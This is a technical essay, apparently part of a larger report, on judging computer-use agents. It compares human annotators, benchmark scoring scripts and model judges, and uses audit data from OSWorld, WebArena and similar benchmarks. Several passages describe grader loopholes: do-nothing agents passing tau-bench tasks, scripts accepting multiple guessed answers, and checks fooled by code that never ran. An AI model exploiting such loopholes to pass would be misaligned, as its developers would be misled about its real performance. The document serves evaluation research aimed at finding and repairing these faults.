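*OSReward* reports that its three annotators were unanimous on 75% of runs. Three people have more chances to differ than two, so the figure to compare with 89.3% is the agreement between pairs. When three people split on a pass-or-fail verdict, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the agreement between pairs is 75% plus a third of the remaining 25%, or 83.3%. The paper also reports a value of 0.797 for a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters. An ordinary alpha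 can't exceed about 0.67 at that level of agreement, so the calibration must have raised it.

The identity that links two programs' errors to their disagreements also applies to people. Microsoft's annotators disagreed on about 20% of runs. If every run has one right verdict, their average error rate was at least 10%, which is about the error rate of the best model judge in *OSReward*. A single person's label is therefore a poor standard for ranking the strongest judges.

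More careful labelling helps, but it takes a lot of time. *OSReward* used six graduate students, who tried out the applications before labelling and had to give a written reason for each verdict. Senior reviewers discussed each of the 282 runs on which the students split, instead of taking a vote. The researchers discarded 109 runs with quality problems rather than force a label, which makes the labels cleaner but probably leaves out some of the awkward runs that a judge meets in practice. The work took 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final set. At that rate, labelling the 51,200 runs of a modest reinforcement learning experiment would take one person about 20 years.

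Senior reviewers still found 18 wrong labels, about 5%, when they re-examined 373 candidates for the hard subset. The rate across the full set is probably lower, since most of the candidates were runs on which the annotators had disagreed.

Differences between labellers can also change a headline figure. In the July 2026 audit, two groups of people reviewed the same 104 failure verdicts without seeing each other's labels or the models'. One group considered 21 of the verdicts (20.2%) wrong and the other 14 (13.5%). With only one group, the headline figure would have depended on which one was hired.

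### Why careful people differ

Some of these differences are slips, such as overlooking a wrong date on a long page. Others arise because people have different ideas of success.

Suppose an agent finds the right product, but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart, and it tells the user so. The agent acted well and the user got nothing. Microsoft's team gives such a run two labels. The process label comes from a rubric, a list of criteria worth points:

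process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

A score of 0.8 or more counts as a success. The outcome label is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The blocked agent gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

The choice between the two definitions makes a large difference. The team's own model judge scored the same runs of two agents on three web benchmarks under both definitions, and the process success rate was higher every time, by 8 to 24 percentage points. The gap was widest for a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, where it succeeded on 63.5% of tasks by process and 39.9% by outcome. Human annotators also agreed less about process (kappa 0.45) than about outcome (0.57).

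The audit's figure of 15.3% wrong failure verdicts depends on a similar choice. It includes 4.7 percentage points from tasks that were broken, for example because a search engine had shut down or a CAPTCHA blocked the way. Those verdicts are wrong if they are meant to show whether the agent deserved to fail. But if they are meant to show whether the user got the result, most of them are right, and the share of wrong verdicts falls to about 10.7%.

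People also differ about how strictly to read an instruction. For example, they may disagree about whether an agent succeeded if the user asked for a table through Resy and the agent booked it through OpenTable. Under Microsoft's guidelines, annotators focus on the main intent, which is usually getting the table, and forgive small matters such as rounding $5.95 to $6. *OSReward* has no equivalent rule about main intent. Under its prompt, a run passes if the agent reasonably completed the task, but a passing run that broke an explicit constraint gets the lowest score on a separate alignment scale, which measures how well the actions matched the user's intent.

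The two teams' written rules lead to different verdicts in other cases:

| What the agent did | Microsoft's outcome label | *OSReward*'s verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compared delivery times correctly, but left the product in the user's cart | Fail | Can pass, with a low alignment score |
| Gave a correct price that it had never looked up | Fail | Fail |
| Added a minor detail from common knowledge, such as that most courses on a site are free to audit | Usually pass | Fail if the detail is a specific part of the answer |

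The cart example is a real run from the Microsoft paper. The paper assumes that users won't forgive an unrequested purchase or a lasting change to their account, so it nearly always counts a side effect as a failure. Lù and colleagues asked their experts about side effects in a separate question, as *OSReward* does with its alignment score. Both methods record the harm, but the success rate doesn't reflect it.

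The middle row would surprise someone whose script checks only the answer, because such a script passes any correct price, however the agent arrived at it. The stricter rule makes sense for measuring whether an agent can use a computer, since a lucky guess doesn't show that it can, but a user who just wanted the price might not care how the agent got it.

Standards for success also differ on whether an agent must complete a purchase. One task in the Microsoft paper says to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon. The rubric asks the agent to reach the point of payment and stop, so an agent that does this can succeed. AgentRewardBench's experts failed the agent that left the cereal in the cart. That shop was simulated and orders cost nothing, which may be why the experts expected the agent to finish.

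### Eight rejected runs out of thirty

The Microsoft reviewer who rejected 8 of the 30 AgentRewardBench passes (27%) reviewed a random sample of runs in which the agent stopped within its step limit.

In the one case the paper illustrates, the agent had to open the listing whose image was a desktop screenshot. It instead opened a listing for a spring mattress, whose image was a phone screenshot. The first annotator seems to have missed this detail. The paper doesn't sort the other seven cases into missed details and differences in the rules, and the reviewer was applying Microsoft's outcome guidelines, which AgentRewardBench's experts had never seen.

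If the experts were wrong about the same share of all their passes, the success rate in AgentRewardBench would fall from 26.7% to about 19.6%. The benchmarks' scripts reported 17.8%, so most of their apparent undercounting would disappear.

This sample doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With 30 runs, the 95% interval for the share of passes that the reviewer rejected is about 14% to 44%. A single reviewer examined only runs that the experts had passed, so the check could lower the success rate but not raise it. Still, even a rejection rate of 14% is high enough that a small difference between a judge's accuracy and a script's on these labels shouldn't decide which one to use.

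### Judging blind and then with the model's reasoning

The labels for CUAVerifierBench came from the experiment in which annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after seeing a model judge's reasoning. The outside annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers, and nearly every run they went on to label had two annotators. In the first stage, which was blind, they saw the task, the trajectory and the rubric without scores. In the second stage, they saw the verdict and scores of Microsoft's judge, the Universal Verifier, and said whether they agreed.

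Of the 34 changes, 31 went from success to failure and matched the judge's verdict. Two more were changes to success that also matched the verdict, and only one contradicted it.

One annotator's comments support the researchers' view that the judge caught failures people had missed. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted its choice because it had set the filters correctly, until the judge pointed out a cheaper car in the same list of results, which anyone can check against the screenshot.

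Alternatively, the judge may have swayed the annotators. They had just committed to an answer when they received a verdict that it was wrong, with detailed reasons, from a system that had apparently examined every screenshot. Annotators are also more likely to defer when asked whether they agree with the judge than when asked to judge the run again. The experiment had no control group to separate the two effects. Some annotators could have taken a second look without reading an argument, and others could have received a wrong verdict with a plausible argument, much like the false audit that Wang and colleagues use to test a model judge.

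The same annotator's other comments suggest something between the two. In a task about UPS drop-off points, the agent listed services that sounded normal for UPS, and the annotator accepted them, but the judge objected that no screenshot showed them. In a house-cleaning task, the agent selected weekly cleaning on one platform but recommended a provider from a different source, without confirmation that the provider offered weekly visits. Nobody showed that either answer was false, but the judge persuaded the annotator to require more evidence and so adopt a stricter definition of success.

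The figures are consistent with annotators becoming stricter in general. The published agreement rates imply that individual annotators passed about 39% of runs in the first stage and 25% in the second. But the two people who labelled each run agreed only slightly more often, disagreeing on 21 runs before seeing the judge's output and 18 after. Their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53, as kappa tends to when most verdicts are the same.

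The judge probably found real mistakes, but the experiment can't show how many of the 31 changes were corrections. The second set of labels is probably better for deciding whether a particular run succeeded, at least where the judge pointed to something visible. A developer should still use the first set to measure the judge, because the judge influenced the second.

The choice of labels affects the paper's main claim, that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The kappa of 0.58 behind that claim uses the second set of labels. With the blind labels, the judge's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the two annotators. Even the blind stage may have favoured the judge a little, since the annotators were reading a rubric generated by the judge's own system.

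### A fair comparison between a judge and a person

Researchers who claim that a judge is as good as a person often compare the judge with a pooled label, such as a majority vote, but compare each person with another individual. The WebVoyager study has the same weakness.

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of runs. Their majority vote is right on 89.6%. A model judge that is also right 80% of the time will match the majority on about 74% of runs. It would appear to beat the 68% agreement between annotators, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

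*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by holding out one person at a time and comparing that person with the median of the others. In the invented example, a fourth annotator of the same skill would also match the majority on 74% of runs, so the judge's advantage would disappear.

They applied the method in November 2026 to ratings of code summaries, commit messages (notes that explain a change to a program) and the readability of code. The best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. The method carries over to computer use, but the result may not, because graded ratings of quality are more subjective than checks of whether a file exists.

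The same study warns against comparing judges with people only on the cases that people dispute. Those cases are chosen because people disagreed on them, so human agreement is bound to be low, whereas the judge's verdicts played no part in the choice. When He, Shan and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person seemed to outperform the others, much as GPT-4-turbo had. *OSReward*'s hard subset is useful for comparing models, but it has the same problem, because the annotators' first verdicts on it would make people look worse than they are.

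### When neither judge has made an error

A script that checks the answer would pass the agent described earlier, which compared delivery times correctly and left the product in the cart. A model following Microsoft's outcome rules would fail it. Both judges would be applying their own definitions of success correctly, so a human reviewer who sides with one of them is choosing a definition. If the reviewer called the other verdict an error, an engineer would be sent to repair a judge that works as intended.

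Such runs also make the arithmetic of a cross-check less reliable, because it assumes that every run has one right verdict. In the CSV example, the 40 disagreements meant that at least one judge was wrong on 20 or more runs. If 10 of those disagreements depended on the definition, only 30 would be evidence of a mistake, and the minimum would fall to 15.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines tasks on which more than one rating is defensible but raters have to pick one. People and models may pick differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and the forced answers alone can't show whether this has happened. The paper finds that forcing a single rating can distort the choice between judges more than ordinary rating mistakes do. Hiring more annotators won't settle these cases if they must still give a single answer.

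A better form would let annotators mark that either verdict is reasonable. It would also ask separately whether the user got the result, whether something outside the agent's control blocked it, whether the agent caused side effects, and whether the agent checked its answer. With those answers, a developer can calculate the success rate under either team's rules and see which disagreements disappear when both judges use the same definition of success. The developer can then investigate the remaining disagreements as possible errors.

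## Which judge is wrong when the two disagree

Some disagreements remain even after both judges use the same definition of success. The script either failed a run that the model passed or passed one that the model failed. Reviewers have checked more than a thousand of the scripts' failure verdicts but only a few hundred of their passes, so there is much better evidence about the first kind.

### Failure verdicts on five benchmarks

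*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026) audited 150 public runs that benchmark scripts had marked as failures. The researchers took 93 from the web tasks in AgentRewardBench and 57 from three agents' runs on the revised OSWorld, and spread the sample across agents and applications. Two models and two groups of people sorted the runs into four categories: real failures, successes the script had missed, tasks no agent could have completed, and runs that could not be classified from their records.

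| Benchmark | What the script checks | Runs | Real failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | The answer, the web address and the page's state | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with checks on images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
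| AssistantBench | The answer, against a reference answer | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

False fails make up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks another 4.7%. WebArena had the highest rate of false fails, at 21.7%, and the researchers blame string matching for all five of them. In one of these runs, the user asked which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five such posts, but the script failed it. OSWorld's scripts wrongly failed 14.0% of its sampled runs because they did not recognise other valid ways to do the task.

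Changing the script would not fix the broken tasks. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

WorkArena's scripts made no detectable mistakes in 24 runs. They read fields in a database, where a correct entry looks the same however the agent made it, while an answer in words can take many forms. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals for the share of false fails are wide: about 10% to 42% for WebArena, 7% to 25% for OSWorld and 0% to 14% for WorkArena. The gap between WebArena and WorkArena is still probably real, because a split as uneven as five false fails to none would occur by chance only about twice in a hundred samples. The samples are too small to show whether WebArena's scripts are worse than OSWorld's.

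The individual labels are less certain than they appear in the table. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, each model agreed with each human group on 76% to 82% of the verdicts. The kappas were only 0.19 to 0.32, compared with 0.59 between the two human groups. The lopsided mix of labels lowers all of these kappas, including the one for the human pair. GPT-5.5 labeled 13.5% of the failure verdicts as wrong, the same share as one of the human groups, but it disagreed with that group on roughly a fifth of the individual runs. Claude Sonnet labeled only 7.7% as wrong.

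The two models disagreed on 74 runs, but on 63 of these they differed only about why the agent had failed. They differed on only 11 of the 150 verdicts. Each model differed from each human group much more often, on 19 to 25 of the 104 reviewed runs. Human labels settled most of the reviewed cases, so the 15.3% total depends more on people's judgement than on the models'.

The reviewers also knew the script's verdict on every run, because they were labeling whether each recorded failure was genuine. This may have made them more reluctant to call the script wrong. Mixing in some runs that the script had passed, without marking which were which, would have prevented this.

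### Newer agents on WebArena

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues reviewed many more failures on a single benchmark, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They tested GPT-5.5 with a structured memory in four configurations, allowing 15 or 25 steps, with or without written guidance on the procedure. The scripts marked 468 of the 660 runs as failures, and reviewers overturned 47 of those verdicts (10.0%).

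The reviewers required strong evidence to overturn a verdict. They looked first at the state of the website, then at screenshots, the results of the actions and the final answer. They used the agent's notes only as supporting evidence and did not accept an incomplete answer or an action that the agent had only planned. Common causes of wrong verdicts were a correct answer in an unexpected format and a successful change that the final check missed. Some agents also reached a valid result but ended the run with an action that the script could not accept.

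In one of the study's comparisons, the corrections nearly eliminated an apparent drop in successes when the agent was allowed more steps. Without the written guidance, the agent originally had 49 recorded successes with a 15-step limit and 43 with a 25-step limit. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57.

A rate of 10.0% is at the bottom of the interval for WebArena in the July audit. The strict rules and the choice of tasks and agent may each explain part of the difference. Both studies identify answer matching as a weakness, and developers have already tried to correct it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes WebArena Verified, a 2025 revision that puts answers in a standard form and then compares them by type, so a date would match however the agent wrote it. This should remove many formatting errors, but it cannot help when the reference answer is wrong.

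### Missing 44% of successes, with 14% of failures wrong

A false-fail rate of 10% to 15% may seem to contradict AgentRewardBench, where the scripts' recall was 55.9%. The two figures have different denominators. Recall is a share of the real successes, and the audits report a share of the runs that the script failed. If p is the true success rate, r is recall and q is the share of runs that the script passes, then

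share of failure verdicts that are wrong = p(1 − r) / (1 − q)

If 1,000 runs have a true success rate of 26%, close to the 26.7% in AgentRewardBench, 260 of them are real successes. With a recall of 55.9%, the script passes 145 of these and misses 115. Its precision was 83.8%, so it also passes 28 real failures, for a total of 173 passes. Of the 827 runs it fails, the 115 missed successes make up 13.9%.

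The script misses 44% of the successes, even though 86% of its failure verdicts are right. The missed successes are easy to overlook because they make up only 14% of the runs it fails.

As agents improve, a larger share of the script's failure verdicts are wrong. If the script's recall and its error rate on real failures stayed the same, about 5% of its failure verdicts would be wrong for an agent with a 10% success rate, and about 41% for an agent with a 60% success rate. An audit of weak agents' failures is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a script's verdict on a strong agent.

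The two sources also agree on each benchmark separately. AgentRewardBench's expert labels imply that 24% of the scripts' failure verdicts on WebArena were wrong, and 15% on VisualWebArena. The July audit found false fails in 21.7% of its WebArena sample and 13.0% of its VisualWebArena sample. The audit drew these runs from AgentRewardBench but had different people label them, so the match is a check on both sets of labels.

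The two overall figures, 14.3% in AgentRewardBench and 15.3% in the audit, are close partly by coincidence. The audit's total includes broken tasks, and more than a third of its runs came from OSWorld, which AgentRewardBench does not cover.

### Faults and repairs in OSWorld

OSWorld's developers have published the longest record of repairs. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months on roughly 300 reported problems. They preferred to change the scoring script rather than the task, so that old and new scores would stay comparable.

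Many of the reports concerned valid results that the scripts had failed:

- A task asked the agent to join two CSV files but did not mention what to do with the second header row. The revised script accepts any reasonable treatment.
- A user wanted double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The blank line between them could be double-spaced or not, and either result now passes.
- The developers had listed a change to the background of VS Code, a code editor, as impossible. Agents did it with an extension.
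- Scripts rejected spreadsheet formulas that were different from the reference formula but gave the same result.

Most of the changes to the scoring functions made them more tolerant. They now ignore currency signs in some cells, allow small differences in colour, and compare PDF pages by overall appearance. This fits the July audit's finding that OSWorld's scripts miss valid alternatives. However, the record may be lopsided because the reports came largely from companies that build agents. These companies have more reason to report a script that fails their agent's correct work than one that passes its incorrect work.

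Other repairs dealt with the starting state. One task asked the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor, which the setup program was supposed to move to the ninth line of a document. If LibreOffice was slow to open, the program could send the key presses before the document was ready. The agent would then start with the cursor in the wrong place, and a correct checking script could fail it even if it had followed the instructions.

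Epoch AI reviewed the tasks after the July 2025 revision and judged that about 10% still had serious errors. One reviewer inspected every task and a second checked a random sample. In one task, the script's expected answer to a price calculation was 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. A model judge that redid the calculation correctly would disagree with the script and be right.

In other tasks, the fault was in the instruction. In one, a user complained that Chrome always opened an unwanted website and asked what to do. A helpful assistant could answer in words, but the script required a change on the computer. Another task was to align text boxes on three slides. One reviewer thought "align" clearly referred to the text, but the other could not tell whether it meant the text or the box.

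Epoch AI's 10% is a share of tasks and includes scripts that are too lenient, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14.0% of failure verdicts in the July audit.

Changes to live websites can do more damage than any flaw in the original script. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. The scripts looked for named elements on pages that had since been redesigned. The researchers estimated that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open agent, by 28 percentage points on that section, the largest loss that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause.

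### Runs that the script passed

The July audit and the WebArena-Lite study looked only at failures. AgentRewardBench's experts labelled both passes and failures, and they rejected 32 of the scripts' 197 passes (16%). By that measure, the scripts' pass verdicts were slightly less reliable than their failure verdicts.

The rate was higher on WebArena, where the experts rejected 17 of 81 passes, or 21%. If the same share of the 192 passes in the WebArena-Lite study were wrong, correcting them would remove about 40 successes, nearly cancelling the 47 that the reviewers added. Newer agents may get fewer wrong passes, but someone would have to review the passes to find out.

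Zhu and colleagues looked for undeserved passes by examining how the scoring works. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist distinguishes outcome validity (a pass means the agent completed the task) from task validity (an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure). Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with outcome validity and seven with task validity.

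Zhu and colleagues found that some WebArena scripts search for the right answer anywhere in the agent's reply, so an agent can pass by giving several answers if one of them is right. A model that scored WebArena's impossible tasks also accepted an empty reply. They estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

The effect was much larger on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Its airline section includes requests that the rules forbid, and an agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged. An agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks. OSWorld has a milder version of this weakness, because an agent that declared every task infeasible would pass the ones that are impossible by design.

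Sometimes a script passes an agent that has done nothing. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, removed a VisualWebArena task that asked the agent to subscribe to a forum because the script checked only that three other forums were absent from the sidebar, which was already true at the start. They also removed a task that the agent could answer from memory. That task accounted for nine of the eleven successes on tasks spanning two sites, although none of the nine runs had opened the Wikipedia pages it pointed to. A model judge that requires evidence would fail those nine runs, but whether the script was wrong to pass them depends on the definition of success.

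The largest search for lenient scripts is part of the *Veritas* study, from November 2026. Zhang and colleagues audited the scripts for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work on real software. These were the public tasks that can run without a display. A model agent read about 43,000 lines of scoring code and looked for points where a verdict would change. For each point, it wrote one result that was slightly wrong and one that was correct but differed harmlessly from the reference.

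The agent reported 723 possible faults. A second agent tried to refute each one, treating any doubt as a refutation, and 158 survived. Zhang and colleagues then tested 70 by running constructed results through the real scripts. They confirmed 36 and refuted two. One test did not run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. In 27 of the 82 tasks, the confirmed faults made the script accept a wrong result or reject a right one.

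Most of the 158 surviving faults were on the lenient side. Ninety-one made a script too lenient and 19 left out a check the task required, while 29 made a script too strict. Many of these faults were identified by reading the code and never tested, so the ratio of lenient to strict faults is less certain than the count of 27 confirmed tasks.

One script for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Another checked a statistical analysis of survival times by searching the agent's code for five text patterns. Code that never ran could satisfy the search, and the script passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. A third script wrongly gave zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

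Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On 33 of 146 tasks, the scripts rejected an agent that did nothing, but they accepted about half of the runs with one skipped step or one slightly wrong value. None of the 146 scripts rejected a correct run with a harmless extra step.

A pass that looks undeserved may still be right. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of correct results, and the official tests accepted 44. Fifteen of those were effectively the same as the original. After people reviewed the rest, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, and only ten revealed real faults in the tests. Counting every accepted alteration as a false pass would have overstated the number of false passes more than fourfold.

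### Why lenient code produces few false passes

The code audits suggest that official scripts are mostly too lenient, but most of the script errors that AgentRewardBench's experts found were successes marked as failures. This is probably because a lenient script passes a failed run only when the result is almost right, and the agents in that study often failed in cruder ways.

The diagnoses in the July audit support this. In 36 of the 122 real failures, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Even a very loose script would fail that run. Better agents are less likely to get stuck like this, so a larger share of their failures may be the near misses that loose scripts accept. False passes could then become more common among failed attempts even if nobody changed the scripts.

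Scripts written by models have shown the opposite weakness of rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, scripts written by Zhang and colleagues' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Seven of the 189 test results got no verdict and counted as errors, but most of the shortfall came from overly strict checks. When a model-written script fails a run that a judge passes, a developer has more reason to suspect the script than if an expert had written it.

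### How much the model's vote should count

The audits give error rates for all of the script's failure verdicts, while a cross-check flags the ones where a model judged the run a success. How often the script is wrong in those cases depends on how lenient the model is.

In *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.1% of successful runs and 11.1% of failed ones. If a script marked 1,000 runs as failures and 140 of them (14%) had really succeeded, Opus would pass about 128 of the successes and 95 of the 860 real failures at those rates. It would disagree with the script on those 223 runs, and the script would be wrong on 128 of them, or 57%. Qwen3-VL-30B would pass nearly all the successes but also about 462 of the failures, so the script would be wrong in only 23% of its disagreements with that model.

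The same calculation works for runs that the script passed. The table assumes that 16% of those passes are wrong, as in AgentRewardBench, and gives the share of disagreements in which the script is at fault:

| Model judge | Script failed the run, model passed it | Script passed the run, model failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 81% |
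| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23% | 98% |

A lenient judge such as Qwen3-VL-30B rarely rejects a real success. If it fails a run that the script passed, that is strong evidence against the script, which is the first thing to check. Its pass on a run that the script failed is only weak evidence against the script, because it passes so many runs.

These percentages are rough because they combine error rates from different sets of runs and assume that a model is as accurate on the runs the script got wrong as on the others. It may well be less accurate on those runs. The percentages also depend heavily on the script's accuracy. If only 5% of its failure verdicts were wrong, the script would be at fault in about 30% of the cases in which Opus 4.8 passed a run that the script had failed, instead of 57%.

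Differences in script quality may help explain why the OpenComputer and SeekJudge comparisons favoured opposite judges.

### When every disagreement counts as the model's error

*OSReward* compared eight model judges with OSWorld's scripts and found that 88% of the models' errors were false passes. This count depends on the script being right every time, so it is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems.

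The July audit makes it possible to estimate how much of the 88% the scripts' own errors could explain.

The judges and scripts disagreed more often on long runs. On runs of up to 16 steps, they agreed 76% of the time, and the reported false-positive rate was 20%. On longer runs, agreement fell to 57% and the false-positive rate rose to 37%. These figures are consistent with the 88% only if the false-positive rate is a share of all runs, not just those the script marked as failures.

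So in 100 long runs, an average model judge passed about 37 that the script had failed. Suppose that 14% of OSWorld's failure verdicts are wrong, as in the audit. Even if the script had failed all 100 runs, only 14 of those verdicts would be wrong, so at least 23 of the 37 passes would be the model's mistakes. If 25% of the failure verdicts are wrong, the top of the audit's interval, at least 12 of the passes would still be the model's mistakes.

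The same reasoning applies to the shorter runs. *OSReward* describes its OSWorld sample as mostly successes. If the shorter runs were too, the scripts marked fewer than half of them as failures, and at most seven of the 20 disputed passes would be due to script errors. The audit covered different agents' runs, so neither estimate is exact. Together they suggest that leniency causes some of these disagreements, and probably most, but that 88% overstates it.

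The comparison with human labels supports the same conclusion. When people supplied the correct verdicts, false passes outnumbered false fails by three to one across all of *OSReward*'s judges. The 88% in the OSWorld sample corresponds to more than seven to one, even though that sample had fewer failures for a lenient judge to pass, which should have lowered the ratio. Longer tasks could explain some of the increase, and the scripts' own false fails are another likely cause.

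### From a disagreement to its cause

The type of disagreement and what the run looks like usually suggest a cause, which a developer can test. Many of the tests for scripts follow from three conditions that Zhu and colleagues set for checks on a computer's final state. The script should accept every state that a successful agent could produce. It should check things that should stay unchanged, and require enough that a trivial change does not pass.

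Tests of model judges can start from the kinds of error that *OSReward* recorded. Two thirds of all the models' errors, measured against human labels, came from accepting an unfinished task. When a model wrongly rejected a success, it was because the agent took an unexpected route or made detours, or because the model found no visible confirmation of the result.

The developer should use the stored run to test whichever judge is under suspicion. When Wei and colleagues ran the same agent twice on the same tasks with the same settings, 12% to 14% of the outcomes changed. A pass on a new attempt therefore wouldn't show that the script misjudged the old one.

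| Disagreement | Symptom | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script fails, model passes | The answer is right but has extra words or another format. | The script compares text too literally. | Submit the reference answer in three other wordings. A sound script passes them all. |
| Script fails, model passes | The result differs from the gold file in a detail that the instruction leaves open. | The script's author did not foresee every valid result. | Make a second valid result by hand and run the script on it. |
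| Script fails, model passes | Every agent fails the task, or the script cannot find the page element or file it needs. | A website has changed, or the task is broken. | Run the reference solution from a fresh start. If it fails, repair or drop the task. |
| Script fails, model passes | The agent's last message claims success, but no screenshot shows the result. | The model has accepted the agent's account. | Look up the disputed item in the stored files or database. |
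| Script fails, model passes | The model's value differs from the reference value, and the model shows its calculation. | The reference answer is wrong. | Have someone work out the answer without seeing either value. |
| Script passes, model fails | The agent did little or nothing. | The starting state already satisfies the check. | Run the script on the untouched machine. It should fail. |
| Script passes, model fails | One value, name or step is wrong. | The script leaves out a requirement. | Take a correct result, change only that item and run the script again. |
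| Script passes, model fails | The reply lists several possible answers. | The script searches for the right answer anywhere in the text. | Submit a reply that contains every plausible answer. |
| Script passes, model fails | The task is done, but the agent also changed something else. | The script ignores the rest of the machine, or the two judges define success differently. | Compare the machine before and after the run, then check whether the definition of success covers side effects. |
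| Script passes, model fails | The model objects to detours or to an unusual method. | The model is too strict about the route. | Check whether the instruction requires a particular method. If it does not, judge the final state alone. |
| Script passes, model fails | The model reports that it cannot see any confirmation. | The result leaves no trace on the screen. | Read the setting or file directly. |
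| Either | Reviewers who inspect the same files still disagree. | The instruction is ambiguous. | Ask two people to do the task from the instruction alone and compare their results. |

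## Whether two automated judges make the same mistakes

A developer who reviews every disagreement between two judges will still miss the runs that both judges get wrong. The number of these runs determines how useful the second judge is. It can vary widely between pairs of judges that are equally accurate.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 15% of runs. If their errors are independent, the second judge is wrong on 15% of the runs that the first gets wrong, so both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of all runs. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of runs. If instead half of each judge's errors fall on runs that the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 7.5% of runs, and they disagree on only 15%.

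| | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges wrong | 2.25% | 7.5% |
| Judges disagree | 25.5% | 15% |
| Share of the first judge's errors that the second exposes | 85% | 50% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 3.0% | 8.8% |

The pair with more shared errors looks better because its judges disagree less. If an analyst saw 15% disagreement and assumed that the judges were equally accurate and erred independently, they would solve 2e(1 − e) = 0.15 and conclude that each judge was wrong on about 8% of runs, when the true figure is almost twice that.

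*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how much a checker's errors overlap with a worker's, using the share of the worker's errors that the checker accepts, because a checker with good overall accuracy can still accept many of them. In the example, the checker accepts 15% of the worker's errors if the two make errors independently and 50% if they share errors.

Two judges' errors also overlap more if both judges are lenient or both are strict. Suppose half of the runs are failures, and each judge wrongly passes 24% of the failures but wrongly fails only 6% of the successes. Each judge is then wrong on 15% of runs. If their errors were independent across all runs, both would be wrong on 2.25% of runs. Shared leniency alone raises this to about 3.1%, even if the judges' errors are unrelated among the failures and among the successes, which statisticians call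 conditional independence.

### How often two models are wrong together

*OSReward* has the best data on pairs of model judges. In July 2026, its 27 judges scored the same human-labelled runs. The average kappa was 0.731 between models from the same family, 0.709 between models from different families, and about 0.71 among the top judges. Choosing a second judge from another developer therefore made little difference to how much the two agreed.

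Kappa is an indirect measure of shared error, since it also counts the runs that both judges get right. A family can also include both strong and weak models, which lowers the agreement within it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at errors alone, mainly on multiple-choice questions, and found a substantially higher correlation between models with the same developer or base architecture. The correlation was also higher between more accurate models. Its main measure was how often two models choose the same wrong option. This measure doesn't work for pass-or-fail verdicts, because two wrong verdicts on a run are always the same.

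*OSReward*'s figures allow a rough estimate of the overlap. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong on 10.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 on 10.5%. If their kappa was 0.71, they disagreed on about 14% of runs, and by the error identity both were wrong on about 3%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 1%. On this estimate, the models share roughly 30% of their errors, so comparing their verdicts would reveal about 70% of each model's errors.

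A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point. If each judge were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the vote would have reached 97%. Even with the 3% overlap estimated above, the vote should have gained more than a point unless all three judges were almost never wrong on the same run. *OSReward* reports that its judges tend to fail on the same hard runs, so the three that voted probably share more than 30% of their errors.

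At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the runs, but this is weak evidence that the pool is useful. A judge that passed every run and another that failed every run would together reach 100%, and their verdicts alone wouldn't show which judge was right on a given run.

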